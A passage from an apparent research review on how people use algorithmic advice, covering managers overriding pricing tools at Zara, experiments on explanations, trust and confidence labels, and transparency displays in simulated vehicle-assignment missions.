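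Banning overrides would have prevented the average loss they caused, but also the gains they brought on growing products. Explaining each recommendation might have helped merchants see where the tool had little data, but so would a label reading "less than a year of sales history". *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, reports that managers' overrides similarly helped when data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but did harm when managers were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. Explaining the forecast does little to change the decision of a manager who knows it is right but has a reason to enter a different number.

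A company can also use an algorithm to screen overrides. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did this in a pricing experiment with 32,000 products in 12 countries. They blocked some of the human-proposed prices that a predictive measure had marked as likely to do badly. Blocking them had a significant effect on average, but the experiment tested this only on the least promising overrides, and the rest may have been worth keeping.

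In the most detailed case, managers at the clothing chain Zara kept overriding a pricing tool that had already proved profitable. The tool recommends price cuts during clearance sales, and it raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot. *Data Analytics in Operations Management* (Mišić and Perakis, 2019) describes another accurate pricing tool, which raised revenue by about 10% in a live pilot at the online retailer Rue La La. After its own pilot, Zara introduced its tool more widely and expected managers to follow it, since their pay rose with revenue.

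Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that Zara's managers often didn't follow a tool's price recommendations. In the winter 2010 sales, managers of countries where Zara owned the shops followed 61.0% of the recommendations, and franchise managers followed 46.4%. When managers departed from the tool's advice, it had typically recommended leaving a price unchanged and they cut it anyway. The median recommended cut was zero, while the managers' median cut was about 20%.

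The managers still followed an old rule of clearing the stock before the sales ended. The tool maximised revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold. Managers were more likely to override it when stock looked likely to be left over. Workload also mattered. Each additional price to set within a product group made managers of Zara's own shops 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommendation, but franchise managers 1.5 points less likely. Busy people may fall back on habit or hand the work to the tool, so the effect of workload on H and CR is hard to predict.

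In 2011, Zara began showing managers on screen their revenue so far as a share of what the initial stock would have brought in at full price. This made no significant difference to how often they followed the recommendations. In 2012, it added each manager's figure from the previous year, and the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe the second change as making the figure interpretable. It gave managers a way to judge their own results against the tool's objective, but it didn't explain how the tool chose a price. The evidence is limited because Zara made the change everywhere at once, so the researchers had to use its own shops as the comparison group. Adherence rose most, by 15.3 points, among franchise managers who had followed the tool least before the change, and fell by 4.7 points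 among those who had followed it most. Some of that pattern could be extreme figures moving back towards the average.

Nobody tested the kind of explanation that seems most relevant to the old habit, such as "keep this price, because selling fewer shirts at €20 will bring in more than clearing them at €10". The case still supports the weak claim, because an accurate tool lost much of its influence on decisions despite a good pilot and suitable pay.

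Companies can also require managers to follow the system. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, an item in a trade newsletter, describes managers who bypassed staffing software because, they said, it overreacted to short lulls and ignored conditions on the floor. In a planning document, Amazon called enforcement its "highest-leverage mechanism". Enforcement raises H and lowers CR, so it improves decisions only where overrides did more harm than good.

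### Tips and lists of inputs

Two sets of experiments tested remedies simpler than a full explanation. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, gave people short tips in a computer game about running a burger kitchen. Players assign chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who work at different speeds, and try to finish four orders in as few steps as possible. The hard part is knowing when to keep a worker idle until a more suitable job comes up.

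The researchers first computed what an ideal player would do. An algorithm then searched for the single if-then rule that would most improve ordinary people's play. Other groups received no tip, a tip that earlier players had voted for, or a tip that copied the ideal player's most characteristic moves regardless of how much those moves mattered. Everyone could earn a bonus for speed.

With a full kitchen, 1,317 people played three rounds. Those who had the algorithm's tip finished the last round in an average of 22.5 steps, against an ideal of 20. Of these players, 35% played perfectly, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. In a harder version with 1,011 people, the chef left after two rounds, and the tip was now "Server should cook twice". In the last round, 19% of the players who received it played perfectly, compared with under 1% of everyone else. Players without a tip needed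 four rounds to play as well as players with the tip did in their first.

The tip worked even though players were given no reason for it. It was also hard to believe, because the server is slow at cooking and players had just learned never to let the server cook. Earlier players had suggested "Server should cook once", which was wrong but more intuitive, and more people followed it. Players didn't know where either tip came from, so distrust of algorithms can't explain the difference. The third tip, "Sous-chef should plate twice", described something an ideal player does, yet people who received it did worse than people with no tip. It directed their attention to the end of the game, when it was too late to save much time.

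Giving players tips is closer to training them than to explaining a recommendation. Players followed the tips more as they gained experience and saw the point of them, and they discovered further improvements on their own. Adding the reason for a tip, such as "this frees the sous-chef to plate later", might have persuaded more players at the start, but Bastani and colleagues didn't test that. Grid operators could practise with similar tips in a simulator, but they couldn't learn by trial and error during a real emergency.

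The other remedy is to help people use information the algorithm doesn't have. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, a list of the algorithm's inputs reduced errors. Such a list is a very small explanation, while teaching people when to depart from the forecast is training. Encouraging people to trust the algorithm more would have been a poor substitute, because they already followed it too closely when they had useful information of their own.

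*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* suggests that companies ask people how much to adjust an algorithm's forecast for information the algorithm lacks, rather than ask for their own forecasts. Suppose the algorithm forecasts sales of 100 and a manager knows of a promotion that will add 30. If asked for a forecast, the manager may say 140, because their guess about ordinary sales is 10 too high. If asked only about the promotion, they can say "add 30", which keeps that error out of the forecast. The paper proves, in a simplified model, that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error. Similarly, a train dispatcher might enter "this platform is closed until six" and let the software reschedule the trains.

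### Keeping people alert as tools improve

The break-even table kept H and CR fixed as the tool improved, but real operators may change their behaviour. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited effort between doing each project well and doing more projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always increases what the two achieve together. If the worker overrates it, they put too little effort into each project, and over some range a better AI leads to worse results. A worker who underrates it still benefits from improvements, but more slowly.

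These results come from a model rather than observations of workers, but they suggest that an accurate performance record would often be a better remedy than an explanation, since the problem in the model comes from a false belief about how good the AI is. Such a record can be hard to compile when people override the tool. Qi and Wang cite an analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which supervisors may never learn whether a machine is better than they are, partly because they don't explore enough.

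Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to supervise AI becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. The earlier inequality shows why if we replace the loss avoided with a bonus for a right decision. Suppose a check takes €5 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, the bonus must exceed €5 ÷ (0.10 × 0.8) = €62.50 to make checking worthwhile. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus must exceed €625.

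An easily checked explanation could reduce this cost. If it cut the cost of effort to €1, the bonus for the 1% tool would only have to exceed €125. This gives designers a reason to consider pay and explanations together, which they have seldom done. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) criticises research on reliance for concentrating on explanations and confidence displays and often overlooking how organisations measure and reward people and hold them to account.

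A company could also stop asking people to review everything. Agarwal and Moehring (2025), who studied fact-checking, found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost no benefit beyond dividing the cases this way. They also found that people gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement and less because they underrated the AI. Explaining the AI's reasoning may not correct this overconfidence.

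Dividing the cases can bring a large gain even if operators don't improve. Suppose the tool is right in 99% of the 80 cases where it is confident and 79% of the 20 where it isn't, or 95% overall. Operators with the same H of 0.92 and CR of 0.60 would lower accuracy to 90.4% if they reviewed every case, but raise it to 96.3% if they reviewed only the 20 uncertain ones. However, if they reviewed only those, no operator could catch a confident mistake before the switches moved.

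## What general experiments show about explanations, trust and decisions

An explanation is worth the time it takes to read only if it improves operators' decisions, whether they review every recommendation or only the uncertain ones. Many experiments have tested whether explanations do this, mostly with students and online workers on tasks such as solving puzzles or judging used-car prices. The results seem to conflict, partly because an explanation can raise trust, raise acceptance or help people spot errors, and often does one of these without the others.

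### Trust

People tend to trust a system slightly more when it provides explanations. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. The average correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.2, so explainability accounted for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The paper calls this correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak on the scale the paper uses, where "moderate" starts at 0.3.

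The correlation also varies widely between studies. Chance accounts for only about 22% of this variation, and the estimated spread implies that the true correlation could range from about zero to nearly 0.4, depending on the setting. Some studies used readable models and others used post-hoc methods such as LIME. Two-thirds measured trust with surveys, and the rest used methods such as interviews. A correlation can't show whether people were right to trust the systems.

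Explanations sometimes have little effect on trust. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna where residents trusted a carbon-footprint tool mainly because researchers rather than a company had built it. Details of how the tool calculated footprints made little difference.

Showing people how the advice turned out may affect their trust more than explaining it. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in two preregistered experiments with 1,511 people. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and predicted how likely each couple was to want a second date. They revised their predictions after seeing those of a model that was right about 79% of the time. Some participants also saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most to the model in general, some saw a chart for the particular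 couple, and some saw no chart. About half of the participants learned the real outcome after each revised prediction.

Ahn and colleagues measured trust by the weight of advice, which is how far people moved towards the model's prediction. Learning the outcomes raised trust by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by 0.09 to 0.15, and only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant. Outcomes therefore raised trust more reliably, but the margins of error are wide enough that the charts could also have had an effect of nearly 0.3.

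Neither the charts nor learning the outcomes made people much more accurate. The charts had no detectable effect, and learning the outcomes reduced errors significantly in only one of the two experiments. One reason is that people who saw outcomes reacted more erratically. They moved past the model's prediction 21.3% of the time, compared with 8.5% for people who didn't see outcomes, and moved away from it 6.6% of the time, compared with 3.2%. When following the model had just made a prediction worse, they followed it less on the next couple of predictions, even though the model was still more accurate than they were on average. A grid operator who stopped using a good tool after one bad recommendation would be making the same mistake.

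### People and software together

The broadest evidence on decisions comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each result as g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

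Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference to these results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to pay less attention to both. That is reasonable as a response to the idea that any explanation will help, but the evidence against explanations in general is weaker. The analysis compared experiments that had explanations with others that didn't, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and software. It also grouped all kinds of explanation together, so the effects of helpful and harmful ones could have cancelled out. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on the type of AI, but had too few studies to test this.

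Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

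In an update on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers with 1,955 results. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The result for explanations was more favourable this time, as people gained more from working with AI when it gave an explanation (p = .002).

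The analysis behind that finding was exploratory and didn't correct for the number of factors tested. The finding also concerns gains over people working alone, which could grow simply because people followed a better AI more often, without spotting more of its errors.

### Heatmaps in a factory and a clinic

The strongest results in favour of explanations come from studies of people doing tasks close to their normal jobs. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to inspect 200 images of circuit boards for defects. All the workers saw a quality score from an AI model and a reference image of a faultless board. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking possible defects detected by the model.

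The researchers measured the workers' performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards they passed and the share of defective boards they caught. Balanced accuracy was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with the heatmap. Workers with the heatmap accepted more of the model's correct assessments and overruled more of its wrong ones. They took no longer, at about five seconds per image. The model alone achieved 95.6%, so workers who saw only the score did worse than the model, while most of those with a heatmap did better.

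The second experiment had 113 radiologists look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. Radiologists with and without heatmaps caught the same share of X-rays with lesions, 90.4%, but the reported averages imply that heatmaps cut false alarms from about 32% of healthy X-rays to about 23%. With heatmaps, the radiologists accepted more of the model's correct assessments but overruled slightly fewer of its wrong ones. The paper's general conclusion that explanations helped experts overrule wrong predictions therefore holds only for the factory experiment.

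Even there, the evidence about wrong predictions is limited. Going by its accuracy figures, the model made only five mistakes on the 200 circuit boards and five on the 50 X-rays. The workers may have been unusually good or bad at spotting those mistakes.

The factory heatmap was easy to check because it marked a specific spot, which a worker could compare with the same spot on the faultless board. If the two looked the same, the alarm was probably false. Like tracing a path through a maze, this check works in only one direction, because an unmarked board could still have a defect that the model missed. A radiologist can look at a marked spot just as quickly, but has no faultless image of the same patient to compare it with, and a faint shadow may or may not be a lesion.

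### Fluent explanations

Explanations written by language models are harder to assess, because a well-written paragraph can sound convincing whether or not the answer is right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested them with visual puzzles, in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel. In the first study, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation in words or as a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

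*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display for people checking the work of software agents, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with the display and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Finding errors faster could still help an operator who has two minutes to decide.

In their second study, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten puzzles each. Twenty students worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability of each option. The AI got four of the ten puzzles wrong. Students shown written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for students shown probabilities.

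With 20 students and four errors each, that means 13 of the 80 errors were corrected, compared with 30. The test across all four kinds of support gave p = .055, so the current version of the paper reports no significant difference. The written explanations and the probabilities also came from different models, so the two groups may not have faced the same errors. The result justifies a larger experiment, but not replacing explanations with probabilities. All four kinds of support raised overall accuracy from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference between them.

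The third study had the opposite result. Eighty students answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI that was again right 60% of the time. Students who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, compared with 47.0% for those who also saw probabilities, 55.5% for those given explanations written by experts and 72.5% for those given explanations written by the AI. Only the last group did better than the AI alone. It also corrected the most AI errors, but still missed more than half.

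Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a written question, while a reader has to translate a paragraph about shapes back into a picture. The probabilities were also less informative on the law test, because the AI was often very confident in wrong answers. But the two studies differed in task, AI models and quality of explanations, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered. The law-test result also conflicts with the earlier experiment on similar questions that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, in which explanations didn't help. Better explanations from newer models may be the reason, but 20 people per group is too few to settle that.

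### More acceptance without better judgement

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were fairly priced or too expensive, with advice that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. Half of each group also got written explanations. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points for those who also saw the separate ones.

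Almost all of the improvement came from people agreeing with the AI more often. With the simplest display, they accepted its advice in 64.9% of cases and made 61.8% of decisions correctly. With both separate verdicts and explanations, they accepted it in 74.1% of cases and made 66.9% of decisions correctly. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time, so accepting it in another 9.2% of cases, regardless of whether it was right, would have gained 6.9 points and lost 2.3. The net gain of 4.6 points is close to the actual gain of 5.1. People would have made 75% of decisions correctly if they had accepted all of the advice.

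Showing people the separate verdicts did some harm. When the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict, people who could see this rejected 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for people who couldn't. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally likely to be right whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same AI model, which could easily make the same mistake twice. A grid tool that displayed two agreeing forecasts from one model could mislead operators in the same way.

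Nguyen and colleagues compared two ways of explaining alerts about cyberattacks on drones. Their 57 participants had some experience with AI but were not working operators. One group saw only the alerts. A second had a dashboard with charts of the factors behind each alert, examples of what would change it and a tool for testing other inputs. A third could ask a chatbot questions about the same material.

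Participants made 62% of decisions correctly without explanations, 74% with the dashboard and 71% with the chatbot. Someone who accepted every alert would have scored 70%. Relative self-reliance, the share of correct first judgements that people kept when the software was wrong, was 0.57 without explanations, 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues think the chatbot's fluent answers may have discouraged people from checking the data. With 19 people per group and only six wrong alerts, the small difference in accuracy between the two interfaces means little. But the lower self-reliance is a good reason for caution about chatbots in control rooms.

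### Why the results differ

The table compares people who had explanations with people who saw only the advice. For the drone alerts, the figures follow from the reported averages if people could only accept or reject each alert. For the law test, the last column counts an error only if the student also found the right answer.

| Task | Source | Accepted right advice, without → with explanation | Rejected wrong advice, without → with explanation |
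|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | Senoner and colleagues | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
| Chest X-rays | Senoner and colleagues | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
| Law test, AI-written explanations | Cohen and colleagues | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |
| Used cars | *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Drone alerts, dashboard | Nguyen and colleagues | 76% → 93% | 30% → 30% |
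| Drone alerts, chatbot | Nguyen and colleagues | 76% → 93% | 30% → 20% |

In every row, people accepted more correct advice when they were given explanations, but they rejected clearly more wrong advice only on the circuit boards and the law test. This is most plausibly because the explanations in those two tasks were easier to check. A worker can compare two spots on a board, and a student can look for the faulty step in an argument. The used-car explanations described how the AI reached its verdict but gave buyers no new evidence about the car.

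Evidence for and against several options may be easier to check than an argument for one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested this kind of support, which Miller proposes, with people choosing which legal provision some illegal online content violated. In the cases where the AI was wrong, people given this support chose the correct provision 28 percentage points more often than people given conventional explanations.

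Whether people benefit from accepting more of an AI's advice depends on how accurate the AI is compared with them. Suppose there are two options, the person and the AI make mistakes independently, and an explanation leads the person to accept the AI's answer in a third of their disagreements, regardless of who is right. With the accuracies from the hotel reviews, only the AI is right in 0.73 × 0.45 = 33% of cases and only the person is right in 0.27 × 0.55 = 15%, so the explanation raises the person's accuracy by (33 − 15) ÷ 3 = 6 percentage points. With the accuracies from the bird task, only the AI is right in 14% of cases and only the person in 22%, so the same explanation lowers the person's accuracy by nearly 3 points. An explanation that is merely persuasive can therefore look useful in an experiment where the AI is much more accurate than the participants.

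Difficulty matters because people who reject a wrong answer have to find a better one. Students working alone solved only a quarter of the visual puzzles, so many of them couldn't have corrected the AI even if they had doubted it. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected explanations to help most when a task is hard but the explanation is easy to check. The puzzles were hard, but the explanations weren't easy to check.

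Expertise seems to help, but less than one might expect. In the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars rejected more of the wrong advice. But Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers, and the heatmap raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, not much less than the 7.7 points for factory workers, so novices can also check advice when it takes only a glance.

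Experts also miss many errors when checking is harder. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of errors that were four points off but only 29% of those two points off. Operators would probably also notice a plan that badly overloads a line more often than one that slightly exceeds its limit.

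These four factors fit the results, but none of the experiments varied all of them. A better test would give the same people easy and hard cases, explanations that take more or less effort to check, and software that is sometimes better and sometimes worse than they are.

### From participants to trained operators

These effects would probably differ in size in control rooms. The participants were inexperienced, and the software was wrong far more often than a company would accept (25% of cases for the cars, 30% for the drones, and 40% for the puzzles and the law test). Participants therefore had more reason to keep checking it than an operator would.

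The factory experiment is the closest match, since the workers knew the products and the model was wrong on only 2.5% of images. Its results also illustrate why avoiding needless overrides can matter more than catching errors when a tool is accurate. Workers with heatmaps accepted 5.1 percentage points more of the right assessments, which improved 0.975 × 5.1 = 5.0% of all decisions. They also rejected 10.5 points more of the wrong ones, but this improved only 0.025 × 10.5 = 0.3% of all decisions. Catching errors would have been the larger benefit only if accepting a wrong assessment did at least about 19 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true on a power grid, but the case for the explanation would then depend on the result for wrong assessments, which comes from five images.

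Unlike the factory workers, operators also have to judge plans whose success depends on future demand. The nearest equivalent to the factory heatmap is a network map that marks the second line at 97% of its limit under Plan A. An operator can use a simulator to check the line's load for any demand they think likely. A paragraph about why Plan A is cheap and effective is closer to the used-car explanations, and would probably lead operators to accept more plans of both kinds.

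## Experiments on assigning vehicles and other military resources

Since about 2015, researchers in the United States and Australia have tested how much information a display should give someone choosing which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. The Australian participants were mostly students, but their task was much like control-room work. They had to balance several aims within a time limit as conditions changed, and software recommended a plan.

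### One mission

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) used this task in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. A map shows two vehicles, which may travel by land, water or air, and the path each would take to a search area. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it. Lower scores are better, and the weight of each score changes from mission to mission. Four symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain and show how much each condition affects one of the scores. A condition counts only if it lies on a vehicle's path. A program called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A and lists the other as Plan B, and the participant has 25 seconds to choose.

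In a constructed mission, the choice is between a ground vehicle and a drone:

| Score (weight) | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time in minutes (45%) | 30 | 24 |
| Discoverability (45%) | 40 | 50 |
| Fuel (10%) | 25 | 20 |

Without a storm, the drone is better on time and fuel, which together have 55% of the weight. A storm on its path adds 10 minutes, so the drone takes 34 minutes and is slower than the ground vehicle. The ground vehicle is then better on time and discoverability, which together have 90% of the weight. If the Recommender doesn't account for the storm, it proposes the drone as Plan A, and the participant should choose Plan B.

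The low-transparency display adds only a table with larger rows for the more heavily weighted scores. To catch the mistake, the participant has to notice the storm, see that it is on the drone's path and add the 10 minutes.

The high-transparency display also marks which vehicle the Recommender rates better on each score, and has bar charts showing how it calculated the scores. Each bar has a symbol above it for every condition the Recommender counted, with the amount that condition added or subtracted. In this mission, the drone's bar for travel time would show 24 with no storm symbol above it. A participant who compares the chart with the map can spot the omission without doing any arithmetic.

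The Recommender may also account for the storm but get its effect wrong. If it adds 4 minutes instead of 10, the drone still seems faster and the recommendation is wrong. If it adds 7, the drone's time is 31 minutes and the recommendation is right despite the error.

### What the fuller display changed

Tatasciore and colleagues gave 131 students 200 missions each, 100 with each display. The Recommender was right on 75% of the missions, and the researchers warned the students that it was "only reasonably reliable". After every mission, the students learned whether they and the Recommender had been right. For 67 of the students, the display also included a label showing the Recommender's confidence.

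| | Low, no label | High, no label | Low, with label | High, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| CR | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Correct decisions per 100 missions | 81.8 | 86.5 | 83.3 | 86.5 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.83 | 2.13 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.39 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.9 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.56 | 4.31 | 4.48 | 4.17 |
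| Trust (1–5) | 2.29 | 2.58 | 2.52 | 2.62 |

The figures for correct decisions are derived from H and CR, and the other figures are averages from *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. Another table in the paper swaps the overall hit rates for the two displays, but the group averages and the text both show that H was higher with the fuller display.

The fuller display improved sensitivity almost entirely because students accepted more correct recommendations. Without labels, it led them to accept 4.5 more correct recommendations per 100 missions and to reject only 0.25 more wrong ones. The effect on H was statistically significant (p < 0.001), while the effect on CR was indistinguishable from zero.

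The bias towards agreeing also became stronger. The paper warns designers that transparency may lead people to over-rely on wrong advice, but that didn't happen in this experiment, since CR held steady.

The gain is modest compared with the students' unaided performance. In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, they chose correctly 83% of the time on average. They did about as well with the Recommender and the simpler display, and reached 86.5% with the fuller display. Some of that improvement may be due to experience, since the practice missions came first.

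The result is still some of the best support for the strong claim. With the simpler display and no labels, students rejected 15% of correct recommendations. If they had kept doing so with a perfect Recommender, only 85% of their decisions would have been correct. They did better than that with the fuller display and a Recommender that was wrong a quarter of the time. But people may stop overriding a tool once they see that it is nearly always right, and better accuracy would then remove much of the need for the fuller display.

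Students trusted the tool more with the fuller display, though the difference was significant only among those who saw no confidence labels. Average trust stayed below the middle of the scale in every group, which seems reasonable because the tool did worse than the students did alone.

### Confidence labels

The Recommender was "highly confident" on half of the missions, where it was right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident" on the other half, where it was right 60% of the time. The students knew these rates. The confidence labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

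The students used the confidence labels, accepting more advice, both correct and incorrect, when a mission was labelled highly confident. With the simpler display, H was 0.89 on highly confident missions and 0.85 on the others, while CR was 0.62 and 0.74. With the fuller display, H was 0.93 and 0.89, and CR was 0.67 and 0.75. The students' sensitivity was about the same with either label.

Tatasciore and colleagues had expected the two kinds of information to work together, so that students would study the charts more closely when they saw "somewhat confident". They found no sign of this. Students took longer over these missions, but the fuller display was no more useful on those missions than on others.

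Labels can also be used to decide which recommendations people should review. The rates above give these shares of correct decisions:

| | Accepting every recommendation | Students, simpler display | Students, fuller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident missions | 90% | 86.3% | 90.4% |
| Somewhat confident missions | 60% | 80.6% | 83.4% |

With the simpler display, students lowered accuracy by reviewing high-confidence advice. Carrying out that advice automatically and leaving students to decide only the other missions would have raised overall accuracy from about 83.5% to 85.3%. With the fuller display, automatic acceptance would not have raised accuracy. Reviewing high-confidence advice with the simpler display becomes worthwhile once a wrong acceptance does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

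Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) in which confidence information worked better. It made pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft less prone to follow bad advice. Low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting all of it was a good policy. Some pilots did so, even though this meant also rejecting the advice when it was correct. In the vehicle task, even the less confident advice was right more often than not, so low confidence alone was never a reason to reject it.

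Graded alarms have also helped people who were doing a second task at the same time. An operator watching several screens may therefore benefit more from a label than a student with a single mission and 25 seconds to think about it.

### Earlier experiments

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department, describes an early version of the task by Mercado and colleagues (2016), in which participants also chose between two plans for uncrewed vehicles. One display showed only the plans. Another added the software's reasoning in text and in a wheel-shaped diagram, and a third also listed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed. Participants accepted about 76% of correct recommendations with the first display, 87% with the second and 89% with the third, so most of the improvement came from adding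 the reasoning.

Effects on people's opinions were less consistent. In Mercado's experiment, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty. When people monitored a robotic squad member in an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, displaying reasoning raised trust, but adding uncertainty did not raise it further. Mercado's participants rated the system more usable when it displayed reasoning and uncertainty, whereas displaying uncertainty lowered usability ratings in a 2016 experiment by Stowers and colleagues. Tatasciore and colleagues, however, count a later paper by Stowers and colleagues (2020) among the studies in which people used advice more accurately without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload.

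Bhaskara describes experiments by Wright and colleagues in which participants guided a convoy through a city and software sometimes suggested a new route. One display gave the reason, such as dense fog in the area, and another added how old the report was. Participants seemed to find the report's age ambiguous, although it is relevant to a convoy commander. The combined rate at which they accepted good advice and rejected bad advice was slightly higher with the reason than without it, and adding the report's age did not improve it further. Bhaskara concludes that showing the reasoning generally helped, but that the most detailed display was not always the best.

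The most worrying result came from Bhaskara and colleagues (2021). As Tatasciore and colleagues summarise it, the fuller display led people to reject fewer wrong recommendations and made them worse at telling right advice from wrong. Other experiments by Tatasciore's group, including one with a second task and one under time pressure, found the more common pattern of better sensitivity, due mostly to a higher H, and a stronger bias towards agreeing.

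Overall, the research on transparency favours fuller displays. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium benefit for speed, but that people also depended more on the automation. The benefit for accuracy may again come mostly from people accepting correct advice.

### When the advice is more reliable

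A tool good enough for real missions would be wrong much less often than one time in four. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) compared a Recommender that was right on 65% of missions with one that was right on 90%. Their 193 participants, students and members of the public, had up to a minute for each of 120 missions. The study used two displays. Both showed the Recommender's final scores, but only the fuller one showed how it had calculated them.

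Participants also had to say whether the Recommender's information was accurate. A hit required both accepting the correct plan and answering that question correctly, so agreeing for the wrong reason did not count. By this strict measure, the fuller display raised H from 0.88 to 0.94 and cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds.

A less reliable Recommender lowered H among participants with the simpler display, but reliability made no significant difference to H among those with the fuller one. An explanation like the one in the fuller display can therefore keep a tool's past errors from leading people to reject its good advice. Engineers could reduce such rejections by improving either the tool's reliability or the display.

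Neither remedy helped much with errors. The fuller display had no overall effect on CR. Among people who had it, CR was 0.76 with the less reliable Recommender and 0.65 with the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants looked at the charts less carefully when the advice was usually right, but they didn't track where people looked, so they couldn't confirm this. The difference is also uncertain, because the broader test of whether reliability affected CR differently under the two displays was not significant (p = 0.12), and each person with the more reliable Recommender saw at most 12 wrong recommendations.

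The more reliable tool still leads to fewer bad missions, even though its lower CR means that operators catch a smaller share of its errors. If it makes 10 wrong recommendations in 100 missions, operators with a CR of 0.65 let 3.5 through. If the less reliable tool makes 35, operators with a CR of 0.76 let 8.4 through.

Trust averaged 2.30 out of 5 with the less reliable Recommender and 3.14 with the more reliable one, and the fuller display made no difference to it. Chen and colleagues wanted transparency to make trust match reliability in this way, although in this experiment people could also learn how reliable the Recommender was from the feedback after each mission.

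### Taking the recommendation away

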